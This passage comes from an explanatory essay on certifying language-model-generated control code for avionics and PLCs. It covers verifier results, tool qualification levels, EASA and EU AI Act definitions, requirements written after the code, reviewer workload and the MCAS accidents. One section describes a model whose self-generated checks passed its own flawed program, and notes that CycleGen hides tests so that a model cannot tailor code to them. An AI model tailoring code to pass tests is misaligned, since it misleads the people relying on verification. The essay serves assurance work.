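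*SemaPLC* (2026) checks generated PLC functions against properties derived from the requirements. It uses a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for one that violates a property, and counts a function as failed if the search is inconclusive. Chen and colleagues ran a reconstruction of the whole SemaPLC system, which also compiles and runs the code, on their 301 tasks with GPT-4o. The system's own checks accepted 75 programs, six of which were wrong, and rejected 42 that were right. A wrong rejection only wastes time, but the six wrong programs would reach the aircraft or the factory if nobody checked further.

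If a proof replaces some of the tests, the developer relies on the verifier. The verifier can miss errors but cannot add them to the code, so even at Level A it needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5, while a language model whose output nobody checked would need TQL-1. Developers who use Embedded Coder likewise rely on a separate tool to check the generated code.

### Whether generated code counts as AI

If a regulator treats a generated controller as AI, the developer may have to follow the guidance for AI as well as DO-178C. The third issue of EASA's concept paper, proposed in June 2026, covers symbolic AI (logic- and knowledge-based AI), which Waller's presentation defines as solving problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the concept paper's opening chapters, explains that EASA distinguishes such systems from traditional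 programs, in which people have coded every rule and can trace it.

The fuel alert can take either form. As symbolic AI, it would consist of a general reasoning program and three pieces of knowledge:

- If the fuel pressure is low, the engine has lost its fuel supply.
- If the pump has stopped, the engine has lost its fuel supply.
- If the engine has lost its fuel supply and the aircraft is airborne, raise the alert.

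The reasoning program combines these statements and raises the alert in the same situations as the single line of code. If an engineer then adds that the pump stops when a certain electrical circuit fails, the program will also raise the fuel alert when that circuit fails, although nobody changed a rule about alerts. Hundreds of such statements make it hard to foresee every conclusion. In the conventional program, a programmer would have had to write the new connection into the code, where a reviewer could trace it.

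A generated line such as "alert if A and (B or C)" contains no reasoning program or knowledge base. In flight it works like a handwritten rule, and it traces to a requirement that people wrote. By this test it is conventional software, and the language model is a tool used to produce it. The concept paper does, however, cover a language model that runs on board as AI.

The legal definition makes the answer less certain. EASA uses the definition of AI in the European Union's AI Act, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". They also say that a system can count as AI because of the techniques used to build it. They exclude basic data processing, which they describe as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the system's life.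 Read literally, the guidelines might classify a rule written by a language model as AI, even if the finished program is one line long. However, they do not mention generated code, are not binding and warn against applying the definition mechanically.

It seems reasonable to ask who decided on the rule. People decided on the rule for the fuel alert, and the model only translated it into code. In the pendulum experiments described earlier, engineers supplied a description of the task and a score, and the model and a search program came up with the rule. That makes the case for treating the rule as AI stronger, although a developer could write requirements for it afterwards and have people approve them.

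Lawyers have criticised the definition itself. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary on the draft guidelines, found no obvious logic behind the examples and said that the guidelines worsened the AI Act's contradictions about rules defined by people. Oddly, the final text excludes from the definition some machine-learned models that approximate well-established optimisation methods. On one reading, this would exclude neural networks that copy an insulin algorithm, even though nobody can read the networks, while the definition would still cover a generated rule that anyone can read.

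Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues report in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* that researchers test-flew rule-based AI pilot systems in the 1990s. These systems were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. The general conclusion at the time was that deterministic knowledge-based systems could meet the objectives of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The test-flown systems still looked hard to certify because they had a very large input space, no intermediate documents between requirements and code, and no qualified tools. A developer who asks a language model to turn a system requirement directly into code would also lack those intermediate documents, and someone would have to write the missing high-level and low-level requirements.

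### Requirements written after the code

A language model can also write missing requirements for existing code, which Charrier lists among the benefits of AI tools. But these requirements may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. Suppose an alert should be raised only in flight, but the code reads "(A and B) or C". A model asked for the matching requirement might write, "The software shall raise the alert if the aircraft is airborne and the fuel pressure is low, or if the pump has stopped." The code would trace perfectly to this requirement and pass every test derived from it, and the tests would achieve full coverage, even though a stopped pump would trigger a false alarm on the ground.

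Defenders of the practice can answer that the order of writing matters less than whether somebody compares the result with an independent statement of what the system is for. The system requirement asks for a warning "in flight", so a careful reviewer would reject the new requirement. Chen and colleagues worked in this order themselves when they built their set of tasks, starting with 305 existing programs and drafting some of the requirements from the code with the help of language models. Two PLC engineers then compared the requirements with the programs, reworded some tasks, corrected some programs and dropped four tasks.

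That check established that the requirements and programs agreed, which is enough for a set of programming tasks. For an aircraft, the reviewers also have to establish that both are right, which they can do only if the requirement at the level above is independent of the code and precise enough to rule out the mistake. The words "in flight" are precise enough to rule out the misplaced bracket, but "warn the crew of fuel supply problems" alone would not be.

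### One model writing both code and tests

When the same model writes the code and the tests, both may reflect the same misreading of the requirement. Kim and colleagues found an example in a controller that had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, which could confirm receipt only after the release. The generated program waited for the confirmation before releasing the workpiece, so it waited forever. The formal properties, which the same system had generated, required the same order, so the program passed its checks.

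CycleGen hides the tests from the model while it writes the code, so the model can't tailor the program to them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a misunderstanding can still affect both the code and the tests. Generated tests remain useful for finding careless mistakes, which vary from one attempt to the next, but are much less useful for finding misunderstandings, which persist across attempts.

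A developer can have a person or a different model write the tests. A different model helps only to the extent that its errors in interpreting the requirement differ from the first model's, as with the two networks that read runway signs. An ambiguous requirement can mislead models and people alike. The simulated machine exposed the workpiece error because its behaviour did not come from the model's reading of the requirement. "Independently verified" means little unless at least one check has such a separate source, such as a simulator, measurements from a real system, or a safety property written by someone who has not seen the code.

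### How much people can review

Suppose a reviewer can carefully check 150 lines of code an hour against their requirements. A model can write 10,000 lines in an afternoon, which would take the reviewer about 67 hours to check, not counting the tests. A hurried reviewer misses more. If 120 of 1,000 programs are faulty, about the rate that Chen and colleagues found among those that compiled, a reviewer who catches 90% of the faulty ones leaves 12, and one who catches 70% leaves 36. EASA warned in its September paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and although it was discussing the people who use AI systems, the same applies to people who review code.

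A compiler, a coding-standard checker, exhaustive tests for small rules and a verifier can reduce reviewers' work by rejecting many faulty programs before anyone reads them. The developer can also limit generated code to small units and refuse code that is longer than the task requires. Reading the code is only part of the work of certification, though, and using a model doesn't change the number of requirements people have to agree on.

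Automatic checks cannot detect some faults, such as the extra TEST_MODE condition or the gripper's fixed waiting time. Reviewers have to find these in code that is mostly correct and looks convincing, which makes it hard to stay alert. None of the studies measured how well people review generated control code, so a developer who relies on human review cannot yet cite a detection rate for it.

### Correct code for a wrong requirement

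Software can pass review, testing and proof and still be dangerous, because these methods check it against its requirements, and the requirements may be wrong. The best-known example is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS was written and certified without machine learning, and its rule was easy to read. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

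MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases, false readings from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

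In their final report of October 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators traced the problem to design assumptions rather than a coding mistake. They found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement. This assumption was consistent with industry guidance but wrong, and it made reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable.

In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board explained why testing had not exposed the problem with Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to unintended MCAS activation. Boeing had rated such activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the control column also shook, and the crew received warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.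 Pilots dealing with all of this at once did not respond as Boeing had expected.

More rigorous software development would not have corrected this, because Level A adds confidence only that the software meets its requirements. The rating mattered more for the system's design, because the certification rules for large aircraft do not allow any single failure to have a catastrophic effect. A higher rating would therefore have ruled out dependence on one sensor. A language model that implemented Boeing's requirements perfectly would have produced the same dangerous function, and a verifier would have proved that the code met those requirements.

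The readable rule made the remedy easy to state. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree, to act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never to push the nose down so far that pilots can't counter it with the control column. Reviewers can check each of these changes against the code.

An international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification found that, before the crashes, the FAA did not know enough about what MCAS did. The US Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. According to the FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, the law obliges the agency to require manufacturers of large aircraft to disclose safety-critical information. This includes the intended functions and failure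 modes of any system that changes an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.
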